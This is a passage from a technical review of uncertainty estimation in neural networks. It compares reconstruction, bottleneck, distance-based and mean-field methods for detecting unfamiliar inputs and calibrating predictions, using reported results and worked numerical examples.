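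Spectral normalisation constrains the weights, so any guarantee it provides holds for every input, familiar or not, whereas a reconstruction loss averages error over training images only. If the second coordinate in the example had been 0 for every training input, a decoder could reconstruct it by always outputting 0, and the loss would not penalise the network for discarding it. A bi-Lipschitz network would still have to map (2, 0) and (2, 8) to different features.

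The guarantee is weaker in practice. It relies on residual layers, which compute f(x) = x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most L < 1, then f multiplies them by at least 1 − L. With L = 0.9, ten such layers could shrink a distance ten-billionfold. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) also points out that the argument does not cover the networks engineers use. These networks reduce the resolution of the image, which merges inputs that differ only in fine detail, and they usually work better with L above 1. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales features, can also raise L. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports that many batch normalisation layers in ordinary trained networks have Lipschitz constants significantly above 1.

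Even a perfect guarantee would preserve the wrong quantity for many purposes. Moving a detailed photograph a few pixels to the left can change most of its pixel values without changing its content, while slightly changing a few pixels can add a tumour to a scan.

### The reconstruction experiment

In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) tested how rewarding a network for keeping information about its inputs affects uncertainty. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits and a convolutional one on SVHN house numbers. After training, they reduced the hidden activations to fewer dimensions and fitted a mixture of five Gaussians per class. They scored each input by its negative log-density under that mixture.

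They first compared layers without any reconstruction loss. Because each layer can only lose information, early layers hold more about the input than late ones. The AUROCs for detection were:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | First layer | Last layer tested | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
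| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

Keeping more information helped in the first two rows and hurt in the others. An early convolutional layer represents local details such as edges, which look much the same after a rotation. In the bottom row, the first layer separates the two sets almost perfectly, but house numbers get the higher density, the same reversal seen in generative models. Keeping information is therefore not enough if the score ranks the two sets in the wrong order.

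Next they added the reconstruction loss at a deep layer of the MNIST network and a middle layer of the SVHN network, and varied its weight λ. As λ rose, the MNIST network got better at detecting clothing images and the SVHN network got better at detecting STL-10 photographs. Low values of λ were enough to improve detection, with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

The results were harder to interpret for inputs close to the training data. Postels and colleagues rotated the digits in steps of 20 degrees and added increasing noise to the house numbers. At each step they recorded the network's accuracy and how well the score separated altered images from unaltered ones. The accuracy curves had the same shape whatever the value of λ, but the detection curves differed widely, and altered images were easier to detect at larger values of λ.

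This matters for abstention because two networks that make equally many mistakes on slightly rotated digits should escalate about the same share of those digits. Here, the share would depend on the weight given to the reconstruction loss, which had no effect on accuracy. Comparing the scores with those of established methods did not show which weight was right. With no reconstruction loss, they behaved like those of Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units switched off, while a large weight brought them closer to those of an ensemble. Postels and colleagues warn that tuning such a weight for detection alone risks overfitting the uncertainty estimate to that one task.

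### Detection and error ranking compared

The follow-up study by Postels, Segu and colleagues, presented at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared both families of methods. Its results for corrupted images and simulated driving scenes, partly described earlier, look different when compared with its detection results. All figures below are AUROCs. The detection and corrupted-image columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

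| Method | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Ranking right above wrong answers, corrupted images | Same, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, entropy | – | – | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| MIR (reconstruction) | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| DCU (contrastive) | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.794 | – |
| SNGP (distance) | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
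| DDU (distance) | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.467 |

DCU was the best detector of unfamiliar images on both sets, but it ranked answers on corrupted images barely better than plain entropy did. MIR also detected unfamiliar images well, but it was much worse than entropy in the driving scenes and scored 0.726 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.762 for entropy. Choosing a method by its detection score would therefore have given little or no advantage over entropy at catching mistakes.

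Postels and colleagues suggest another cause besides the irrelevant details in the features. A density over features captures which inputs are common but treats the network's weights as certain, so it leaves out uncertainty about the weights.

They also varied the strength of each method's regularisation on MNIST and measured how well the scores ranked answers as the digits were rotated. The rank correlation between regularisation strength and ranking quality was 0.96 for MIR, but its absolute value was only 0.43 for DDU. For DUQ it was −0.83, so a stronger gradient penalty went with worse ranking. They also found no strong link between the strength of the distance constraints and detection, which they attribute to the reliance on pixel distance.

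The MIR result seems to settle the earlier ambiguity in favour of a large weight, but probably only for this task. Rotation is the main reason the network misclassifies these digits, so any score that detects rotation will also rank mistakes well. Blur and rain are different because a network can detect them and still classify the image correctly.

### Evidence against reconstruction

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that a reconstruction loss did not prevent feature collapse. On toy data, some features that did not help classification still vanished. The loss slightly improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100.

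Distance constraints reduced collapse and improved detection on simple image sets. However, they made the classifier less accurate on shifted data and did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. Charpentier and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with coloured digits. A network forced to represent colour can misclassify a digit when its colour changes, even though its shape is the same. Making an abstaining system more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs can therefore lead it to give more wrong answers on inputs it should have handled.

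Pretraining on more and better data helped more consistently. For a ResNet-50 classifying CIFAR-100 images, pretraining on ImageNet raised the detection AUROC of DUE, a method related to SNGP, from 0.800 to 0.902. Part of this gain may come from overlap, since STL-10, one of the five unfamiliar test sets, consists of images taken from ImageNet.

### Why a penalty and a reward can both help

Alemi and colleagues improved detection of unfamiliar inputs by penalising information about the input, while Postels, Blum and colleagues improved it by rewarding the same information. The two results are compatible because, for detection from features to work, unfamiliar inputs must have different features from familiar ones and the score must reflect the difference.

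The reconstruction loss helps with the first requirement because it keeps features that don't affect the label but may distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The bottleneck helps with the second because training it produces a density over codes, so the rate can be used as a score.

The studies also used different baselines. Alemi and colleagues compared the rate with the entropy of an ordinary classifier, so both the score and the training differed. Postels, Blum and colleagues used the same density score with and without the reconstruction loss, and Fischer kept the score fixed when comparing weak and strong penalties on the ordinary bottleneck. In both of these experiments, keeping more information gave better results.

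In the two-coordinate example, the exact bottleneck optimum discards the second coordinate for any positive β, since keeping it raises the information penalty without improving the prediction. The rate could not be used to detect (2, 8) either. A small β probably works in practice because the penalty is too weak to remove such features completely.

The bottleneck's objective encourages features to store less information about the input, and the 2020 paper notes that bottleneck training regularises the features towards a prior. Yet Postels and colleagues class the bottleneck among methods that force features "to store more information about the input", and the 2022 taxonomy again lists it under informative representations. Grouping the methods together is reasonable as a description of the score, since both use a density over features, but misleading about training.

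Compression can also help by making familiar features less variable. If an unfamiliar input lands 3 units from a class centre and the class has a standard deviation of 1, it is 3 standard deviations away. If the standard deviation halves and the unfamiliar input stays where it was, the distance becomes 6 standard deviations. This may explain a result by Harun and colleagues that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) describe in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Stronger "neural collapse", in which the features of familiar inputs from the same class contract towards a single point, improved detection but made networks generalise worse to shifted data. Neural collapse is different from feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs become indistinguishable from familiar ones.

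Extra information also makes the score harder to compute well. When Charpentier and colleagues gave one method a more flexible density model, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.510 to 0.729. But a density model that fits familiar features better does not always detect unfamiliar inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to ImageNet features, then worsened the fit by moving the covariances towards the identity matrix, and found that detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

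They also measured how much irrelevant features impair detection. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. The 32 directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on two others. Rewarding a classifier for keeping more information cannot solve this problem, because the reward does not indicate which of the retained features will matter.

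### A second network for what the first discards

In *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhao and Cao (2022) train a second network on the information the first leaves out, instead of making one network keep more. For example, a classifier might recognise dogs by their heads alone and confidently label any object with a vaguely similar head as a dog. A second network that relies on the body could give a different prediction.

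If D denotes the first network's features and C the second's, the second should maximise

I(C;Y) − β I(X;C) − α I(D;C)

This still penalises input information, but the last term also penalises overlap with the first network. Zhao and Cao do not estimate any of these quantities. They build the second network's features from components, give slightly lower weight to components that resemble the first network's features, and train on the labels as usual. The final prediction is the average of the two networks' probabilities, and the score is the highest averaged probability.

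Adding the second network raised the average AUROC across eight unfamiliar image sets from 0.787 to 0.819 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set, and from 0.752 to 0.769 when Mini-ImageNet was. These gains are modest given that they require a second network. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the system still accepted 65% of the unfamiliar ones.

On familiar CIFAR-10 images, each network alone was overconfident, but their average was almost perfectly calibrated. Averaging can reduce overconfidence by itself, so this does not show that the discarded information was responsible. The detection results are somewhat stronger evidence, because ordinary ensembles needed about five networks to come close to the pair. Zhao and Cao did not test calibration under shift, and they expect the method to fail when the training images contain little further information about the label.

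### Large pretrained encoders

Encoders trained on large, varied image collections can keep information about their inputs without an extra loss term. Yang and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They kept its weights frozen and scored each image by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the training images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, this detector accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from a new class in the same domain.

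If these figures held for the chest X-ray classifier, the detector would flag almost every photograph of a cat but accept most X-rays showing a disease absent from the training data. Fine-tuning on the labels changes these error rates. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 accepted 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of images from new classes within the domain. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings back feature collapse.

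They also tried contrastive training, but the model still failed to reject 32.9% of images from other domains. The version they used groups images by class, so unlike DCU's training, it did not reward keeping the details of individual images.

Their solution uses two sets of features. A filter based on frozen DINOv2 features first rejects images from other domains, with its threshold set to reject 1% of training images. A detector based on the trained classifier's features then checks the rest. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) extends the idea to several encoders, on the grounds that CLIP retains information about the match between images and text, DINOv2 about fine-grained content, and ResNet-50 about texture. It takes the minimum of the encoders' scores and sets one joint threshold on familiar data,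 so that false alarms from separate thresholds don't add up.

Feature collapse decreases only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although no deployed detector can train on the unfamiliar images it will meet. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult ImageNet test was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features.

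Density estimation also becomes a problem again when features are high-dimensional. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats direct density estimation on DINOv2 features as unreliable and instead uses the angle between an image's features and the nearest class average.

No single score works best for every encoder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that for fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how poorly a few main directions of the training features could reconstruct an input's features. In every architecture they tested, simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at catching mistakes on familiar images. They also used eight measures of neural collapse to predict which detectors would suit a new network, without any unfamiliar images. When they moved from one convolutional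 architecture to another, the average shortfall in performance from the best detector was 55–80% smaller with this method than with the strongest fixed choice.

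## Regression networks with a latent noise variable

Some regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class, have a latent variable that represents whatever affects the outcome but is missing from the data. For example, if a network predicts a patient's response to treatment from body-mass index, the latent variable could be the patient's unrecorded stress that day. This variable should carry no information about the input, unlike the latent variables in the models so far, which described the input and so had to carry some.

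The model is

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

where f is a network with weights W, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. The latent noise variable z has a Gaussian prior and takes a new value for every example, independently of x. Because z passes through the network, the noise in y can grow with x, lean to one side or split into two groups, none of which ε alone could produce.

### Noise in the world and ignorance of the weights

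Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate two kinds of uncertainty in this model's predictions. Noise in the world comes from z and ε, and more data cannot reduce it. Ignorance of the weights comes from the spread of the distribution over W, and more data usually reduces it. Measured by entropy, the second kind is the predictive disagreement I(y;W|x) defined earlier. Measured by variance, the split is

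variance of y = variance over W of the mean prediction + average over W of the noise variance

Suppose the network computes Wx + z, where the weight W has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise z has variance 1. At x = 2, the weight contributes 0.04 to the output variance and the noise contributes 1. At x = 50, the weight contributes 25 and the noise still contributes 1. A system that abstains on unfamiliar inputs needs the weight's contribution separately, because the total variance can also be high for a familiar but noisy input.

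Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on 750 points clustered around x = −4, 0 and 4, with the strongest noise at 0. Disagreement was highest in the gaps between clusters, but total uncertainty did not single out the gaps. They then used each measure to choose new points to label over 150 rounds. Choosing by disagreement gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79 (higher is better), compared with −1.92 for total uncertainty. On a simulated two-dimensional system the figures were 1.18 and 0.57, but on data with two branches the two methods were about equal.

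Depeweg and colleagues obtained these results by minimising an α-divergence with α = 1, rather than by using the ordinary ELBO, which corresponds to α = 0. With α = 1, the split resembled the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the reference for exact inference, but with lower values of α, including 0, it did not.

### A wrong weight that fits equally well

Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain how training can go wrong, using a network with a single hidden node. Its output is W(x + z) when x + z is positive, and a fixed fraction of that when x + z is negative. Now pick a number C between 0 and 1, divide the weight by C, and replace every z with ẑ = (C − 1)x + Cz. The output stays the same, because

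(W/C)(x + ẑ) = (W/C)(Cx + Cz) = W(x + z)

Both versions therefore have the same likelihood, but ẑ now depends on x, which violates the model's own assumption.

The joint posterior over the weight W and all the latent values can still favour the wrong version. It multiplies the likelihood by the prior density of W once, and by the prior density of z once for every training example. A Gaussian prior favours values near zero, and the replacement can bring the latent values closer to zero on average.

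Let W be 2, let z have variance 1, and let x have mean 0 and variance 4. With C = 0.8, the average square of ẑ is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² = 0.8, down from 1. This raises the log prior density of ẑ by an average of 0.1 nats per example, or 100 nats over 1,000 examples. Raising the weight from 2 to 2.5 lowers its log prior density by 1.1 nats under a standard Gaussian prior, and the gap between the gain and this penalty widens with more data. Yacoby and colleagues proved that, for any bounded prior on the weights, the probability that some wrong version scores higher than the true one approaches 1 as the data set grows. They proved the same for networks with a full hidden layer.

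The error becomes visible on new inputs. During training, the fitted latent values at x = 4 average −0.8, so the average output is 2.5 × (4 − 0.8) = 8, which is correct. For a new patient the outcome is unknown, so z cannot be inferred from it and the model draws z from the prior, which has mean 0. Ignoring ε, the prediction at x = 4 then has mean 10 and standard deviation 2.5, both a quarter higher than the true values of 8 and 2.

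In a more extreme version, the network gives x no weight and each z encodes its training outcome y. The network then fits the training data perfectly, but its predictions for new inputs do not depend on x.

The proof concerns only the highest point of the joint posterior. In the one-node example, averaging over z before comparing weights would favour the true value, because outcomes at x = 4 average 8. It is not known whether the same holds for larger networks. Engineers can rarely do this averaging exactly, so they fit a mean-field approximation to the joint posterior and then discard the latent values.

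Yacoby and colleagues found that such approximations tend to end up near the wrong peak. On three synthetic problems, they started training either from the true values or from the joint posterior's peak. Starting from the peak gave a higher ELBO in all five draws of each data set. For one problem, in which z switches between two curves, it also gave a higher ELBO than every other start in four of the five draws, so better optimisation alone would probably not help there. On the other two problems, a different starting point gave a higher ELBO than the peak in eight of ten draws.

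### Noise-constrained approximate inference

Their remedy, noise-constrained approximate inference, has two steps. In the first, they initialise the model by training an ordinary network on the same data, copying its weights into the means of the weight distribution, and setting the mean of every z to 0. The weights then have to fit the data before the latent values can.

The second step adds two penalties, so that training maximises

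ELBO − λ₁ I_q(x;z) − λ₂ D(q(z), p(z))

where D is a measure of the difference between the aggregate posterior and the prior. The last term plays the same part as the matching term in InfoVAE, but mutual information has the opposite sign from InfoVAE's reward. Exact inference would satisfy both constraints, so in principle the penalties do not conflict with the model.

In practice, neither I_q(x;z) nor the mismatch with the prior can be computed as written. I_q(x;z) requires the distribution of z given x alone, averaged over possible outcomes y, but each x usually comes with a single y. Using the distribution of z given both x and y instead can produce a positive value even when inference is exact. Training can make common measures of the mismatch with the prior small just by widening every latent distribution. If every latent distribution equals the prior, the mismatch is zero, but z has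 undergone posterior collapse.

Yacoby and colleagues therefore apply the penalties to the means of the latent distributions. They penalise the correlation of these means with x and with y, and use a statistical test to check whether the means look Gaussian. They describe these substitutes as somewhat heuristic. The penalty on correlation with y is questionable because z is supposed to affect y, so even correct latent values will usually correlate with it.

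### Results on eleven data sets

The experiments covered five synthetic data sets and six real ones, including measurements of yachts, wines and buildings' energy efficiency. Yacoby and colleagues trained each model from 10 random starts, kept the one with the best likelihood on validation data, and averaged the results over five splits of the data. They also used validation data to decide whether to apply the penalties or only the careful start. A dash in the table means they chose the start alone.

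| Data set | Information between x and z: mean-field | Careful start | With penalties | Test log-likelihood: mean-field | Careful start | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Tail | 0.243 | 0.051 | 0.036 | −1.867 | −1.481 | −1.426 |
| Goldberg | 0.229 | 0.020 | 0.046 | −1.026 | −0.962 | −0.963 |
| Williams | 0.982 | 0.519 | – | −1.033 | −0.414 | – |
| Yuan | 0.240 | 0.283 | – | −1.278 | −1.211 | – |
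| Depeweg | 0.428 | 0.032 | – | −2.342 | −1.973 | – |
| Lidar (real) | 0.667 | 0.373 | 0.842 | 0.129 | 0.269 | 0.263 |
| Energy (real) | 0.139 | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.573 | 0.862 | 0.898 |

On Heavy Tail, measured information fell from 0.243 to 0.036 and the fit improved clearly. But the careful start alone lowered the information to 0.051, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between splits. Validation selected the penalties on only five of the eleven data sets. They had the largest effect on the wine data, where they raised the log-likelihood from −1.147 to −0.849. The experiments therefore support the careful start more strongly than they support penalising information.

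Measured information is also an imperfect guide to model quality. The selected version beat the mean-field approximation in test likelihood on all eleven data sets, but its measured information was lower on only seven. On Yuan, the careful start did not lower the information, and adding the penalties brought it to 0.254, still above the mean-field value of 0.240. Yacoby and colleagues write that dependence fell on every data set, but their tables contradict this.

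On Heavy Tail, the mean-field model made the kind of error the one-node example predicts. Its 95% intervals contained 94.7% of test outcomes but were 6.79 units wide on average. With the penalties, intervals of 5.43 units contained 94.9%. A system that escalates cases with wide intervals would therefore have escalated too many familiar cases if it used the mean-field model. A Bayesian network without z produced intervals that were too narrow, at 2.98 units, and contained only 74.2% of outcomes.

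The simpler network had a higher log-likelihood than the constrained model on one data set, Energy (1.281 compared with 0.898). But only 81% of test outcomes fell within its 95% intervals, compared with 94.5% for the constrained model. The constrained model is therefore the better choice on Energy for an operator who needs reliable intervals.

### What an information reward would do here

InfoVAE's reward would push this model in the wrong direction. In the one-node example, setting C = 0.6 changes the weight to 3.33 and gives ẑ = −0.4x + 0.6z. If x is Gaussian, the new latent values match the prior exactly, with variance 0.16 × 4 + 0.36 = 1. Matching the aggregate posterior to the prior therefore cannot rule them out, and they fit the training data as well as the true values do.

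The two versions differ only in the mutual information between the latent variable and x, which is 0.51 nats per example for ẑ and zero for the true z. If each latent value has its exact distribution under the true model, transformed in the same way for the wrong version, the ordinary ELBO is higher for the true weight by 0.51 nats per example. Setting InfoVAE's α to 1 removes this difference for every λ, and with a larger α the objective is higher for the wrong weight.

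Some information in z is legitimate. The observed data here are pairs of x and y, and the total splits as

I(x,y;z) = I(x;z) + I(y;z|x)

The last term, I(y;z|x), measures how much information an outcome gives about the noise once the input is known. For example, if a patient responds much worse than expected, the model can infer that stress was probably high. The other term should be zero, and a positive value means that z contains information about the input. Rewarding the total does not distinguish between the two terms. Rewarding only I(y;z|x) would also be unsafe, because a network could score very highly by ignoring x and storing each outcome in z.

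In some regression networks, the latent variable has to be informative about x. The method in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) treats each measured input as a noisy reading of a latent true value, which it estimates along with the network. Penalising the dependence between the reading and the true value would defeat the model's purpose.

Changing the prior on z is unlikely to solve the problem. According to Yacoby and colleagues, any fixed prior that is independent of x continues to influence the joint posterior's peak as data accumulate, because each new example brings a new latent value. Leaving the distribution of z free may not be safe either, because the data might then fail to determine the parameters. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) treats this as a fundamental question for related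 models of latent traits and classes.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Yacoby and colleagues tested on held-out data from the same sources as the training data, so their results give little evidence about strongly unfamiliar inputs. The real data sets had between 221 and 1,600 examples. The networks were kept small, with one or two hidden layers of 5 to 50 nodes, so that the problem would appear. Yacoby and colleagues present the method as an extension of their theoretical analysis, not as ready for safety-critical use.

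The one-node example suggests that the error could be worse far from the data. With the wrong weight of 2.5, the prediction at x = 20 has mean 50 and standard deviation 2.5, so its 95% interval runs from about 45 to 55. True outcomes have mean 40 and standard deviation 2, so nearly all of them fall outside that interval. Intervals that were too wide for familiar inputs would not help here, because the error in the mean grows with x while the predicted noise does not. The operator could recognise that the prediction is unreliable only if the distribution over the weights were wide enough.

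On a synthetic problem, Yacoby and colleagues compared estimates of noise and of uncertainty about the weights with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The model with constraints on z identified the noisy regions well, and the disagreement among its predictions rose near the edges of the data, as it should. But both this model and the unconstrained one underestimated uncertainty about the weights where training data were sparse. They attribute this to the mean-field approximation over the weights, which the constraints on z don't change.

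## Mean-field distributions over network weights

Constraining the latent noise variable did not stop the mean-field networks from being too certain about their weights where training data were sparse. Trying to correct this with a mutual-information reward that treats the weights as the latent variable and the whole training set as the observed data makes the networks even more overconfident on many unfamiliar inputs, because in practice the reward amounts to a lower KL weight, which narrows the weight distribution. The narrower distribution can improve predictions on familiar inputs, where mean-field models are often too uncertain.

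### Estimating the information in the weights

Let D be the training set, w the weights and q(w|D) the approximate posterior that training produces. The information that the weights hold about the data is

I(w;D) = E_D[KL(q(w|D) ‖ q(w))]

where E_D averages over data sets that might have arisen, and q(w) is the average of the posteriors they would produce. With a single data set, q(w) is the same distribution as q(w|D), so the formula gives zero however much the network has learned. Even with 100 networks trained on 100 separate data sets, the estimate could not exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, for a network that may have millions of weights.

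Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, also regard averaging over all possible data sets as unrealistic. To measure the information at all, they built a model with one parameter and generated its data sets from a known distribution. Even for this model, an upper bound based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive predictions are to small changes in the weights, was too high by orders of magnitude. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) gives another computable upper bound, for a prior under which every order of magnitude is equally likely. An upper bound is suitable as a penalty, because lowering it limits the information, but not as a reward, because training could raise the bound without raising the information.

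As with codes, the average KL term equals this information plus a mismatch with the prior, KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)). InfoVAE can weight the two separately because it can sample from the aggregate of all the codes. A designer with a single data set cannot sample from q(w), and so can only scale the whole KL term. Rewarding information with weight α then means using a KL weight of 1 − α.

### How mean-field noise limits learning

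The cap that Kunze and colleagues found on the information in mean-field weights follows from a short argument. The data depend only on the noisy weight, so they cannot share more information with the weight's mean than the noisy weight does. For a prior variance σₚ² and a noise variance σ², the limit per weight is

½ log(1 + σₚ²/σ²)

According to Kunze and colleagues, when the variances are also learned, the cap is 0.45 bits per weight at the standard KL weight. It rises only to 0.68 bits at a KL weight of 0.01, and falls to 0.12 bits at 10 and 0.014 bits at 100.

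These figures are averages over the noise levels that are plausible under the equivalent noisy model. At a KL weight of 1, the average noise variance in that model is 3, three times the prior variance. A trained weight can have much less noise, and at a noise variance of 0.167 the formula allows 1.4 bits. Kunze and colleagues also caution that the known links between this information and overfitting assume exact inference in the noisy model, which their training does not perform.

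Whether storing more information in a model's weights improves its confidence depends partly on how much data it has. Kunze and colleagues trained autoencoders on only 200 clothing images, with the noise set to allow 5, 2 or 1 bits per weight. At 5 bits, the reconstructions were overconfident, with most pixels nearly black or white. At 2 bits, the model produced sensible images with grey pixels where it was unsure. At 1 bit, it learned nothing useful. On a data set this small, a reward that raised the capacity from 2 bits to 5 would have made the model's confidence worse.

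### Narrow weights and wide predictions

A mean-field approximation can give a variable a variance of 0.19 when its true variance is 1, but an operator relies on predictions, each of which combines many weights. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior can be computed. It assumes that the prior and the noise level are correct, so every error comes from the approximation. The mean-field and exact posteriors have the same mean, so their predictions differ only in variance.

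The mean-field approximation is known for underestimating predictive variance, and it does so on average over inputs that point in all directions equally often. But along the direction in which the training inputs vary most, its variance is never too small and is usually too large. Odgers and colleagues also proved that the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the exact posterior, is always exactly 1. A model that is overconfident in many directions must therefore be underconfident in at least one other, sometimes severely.

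Their main theorem is that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one. The proof also gives the size of the excess for N training examples:

average excess = noise variance / (N × prior variance) × (total exact weight variance − total mean-field weight variance)

The more the mean-field approximation underestimates the variances of the weights, the more it overestimates the variance of predictions on familiar inputs. This happens because data often determine one combination of weights precisely, such as their sum, but leave another, such as their difference, almost free. The approximation treats the weights as independent and so cannot represent this, which makes its distribution too wide for the sum and too narrow for the difference.

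### Two weights worked by hand

A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how large the errors can be and what a lower KL weight does to them. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with noise of variance 1, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. The two features are equal in every training input, and the squares of each sum to 5. The exact posterior then has the precision matrix

[[6, 5], [5, 6]]

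In training, x₁ always equals x₂, so the data strongly constrain w₁ + w₂ but do not constrain w₁ − w₂ at all. For an input of length 1, the exact predictive variance is therefore 1/11 (about 0.091) when x₁ = x₂, and 1, the same as under the prior, when x₁ = −x₂.

The mean-field variance of each weight is 1/6, so every input of length 1 has a predictive variance of 1/6. This is 1.83 times the correct value for the familiar input and 0.17 times the correct value for the unfamiliar one. The two ratios average 1, as the theorem requires.

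Halving the KL weight has the same effect as counting every training example twice. The diagonal entries of the precision matrix rise from 6 to 11, so both mean-field variances fall to 0.091. This value is exactly right for the familiar input but now 11 times too small for the unfamiliar one.

A cold posterior is the whole posterior, including the prior, raised to the power 1/T for some temperature T below 1 (or above 1, for a warm posterior). Lowering the KL weight is a related change, but it affects only the balance between the likelihood and the prior. In this kind of regression, a cold posterior multiplies every variance by T and does not change the mean. The table gives the slope of the model's average prediction along the data, as a share of the least-squares slope.

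| Posterior | Slope along the data | Variance, familiar input | Variance, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Mean-field, KL weight 1 | 0.909 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Mean-field, KL weight 0.5 | 0.952 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Mean-field, cold, T = 0.545 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Mean-field, warm, T = 6 | 0.909 | 1 | 1 |

The exact variances for the two inputs differ by a factor of 11, while the mean-field variances are equal. A temperature multiplies both mean-field variances by the same factor, so no temperature can correct both. Raising the KL weight does not correct even the variance for the unfamiliar input. With a KL weight of b, that variance is b/(b + 5), which stays below 1 however large b is.

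Lowering the KL weight also moves the slope towards the least-squares value, because it weakens the prior. Odgers and colleagues therefore prefer a cold posterior when the aim is to match exact predictions. However, variational methods usually change the KL weight instead because that is simpler to implement.

Suppose a system escalates whenever the standard deviation of the predicted mean exceeds 0.5. With the exact posterior, the standard deviation is 0.30 for the familiar input and 1 for the unfamiliar one, so the system accepts the first and escalates the second. With the mean-field posterior, it accepts both. Cooling that posterior leaves both below the threshold, while warming it to T = 6 makes the system escalate both. Choosing a new threshold for each temperature would not help, because in linear regression temperature preserves the order of all inputs by variance and so cannot change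 the AUROC of a detector based on that variance.

In this example one can compute the information in the weights, because the model specifies how likely other data sets are. For the same training inputs, the exact posterior contains 1.20 nats of information about the outcomes, and the mean-field posterior contains 0.93. Halving the KL weight raises the mean-field value to 1.24, so it does act as an information reward. But all of this information is about w₁ + w₂. Halving the KL weight also reduces the variance of w₁ − w₂, although the data contain no information about that difference.

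Mean-field variance can still reveal inputs with a feature that was absent from training. If x₂ had been zero throughout training, the exact posterior would have no correlation, and the mean-field approximation would correctly leave w₂ at its prior variance of 1. But the variance may not reveal a new combination of features that were each common in training.

### From 2 weights to 1,024

Odgers and colleagues ran experiments on the same kind of data, with all features equal in every training input. With two weights, the mean-field prediction for a familiar input was close to the exact one. With 1,024 weights, it was almost indistinguishable from the prior, although the exact posterior was still narrow in the direction of the data.

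This happens because each mean-field variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances along the principal directions. With 1,024 weights, 1,023 of those directions still have the prior variance. If the evidence from the two-weight example were spread over 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance would be 0.99 in every direction, but the exact variance along the data would be 0.091. Correcting the mean-field variance for familiar inputs would require a KL weight of 1/1,024 instead of 1/2, and would make the variance 11 times too small in the other 1,023 directions.

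They then measured the negative log-likelihood of test data over a range of temperatures, averaging over 10,000 repetitions. For familiar inputs, a temperature below 1 was best in both cases. With 1,024 weights, the best temperature was much lower and the improvement much larger. Cooling too far did less harm than cooling too little, because extreme cooling reduces the posterior to its single best estimate, whereas the uncooled model had hardly reduced its uncertainty.

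For inputs at right angles to the training data, the best temperatures were different: above 1 with two weights and about 1 with 1,024. The larger model needed little adjustment because its mean-field variance was already close to the prior variance, which is the correct value in those directions. Cooling it to suit familiar inputs would therefore worsen its nearly correct estimates for inputs at right angles to the data.

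### Real data and a small neural network

The pattern also appeared in regression tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. Odgers and colleagues turned each input into 500 features, each measuring how close the input was to some fixed centre, and fitted a linear regression on these features. To create an unfamiliar test set, they sorted the data by one original feature and split off part of it. For 15 random splits of each data set, they found the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance.

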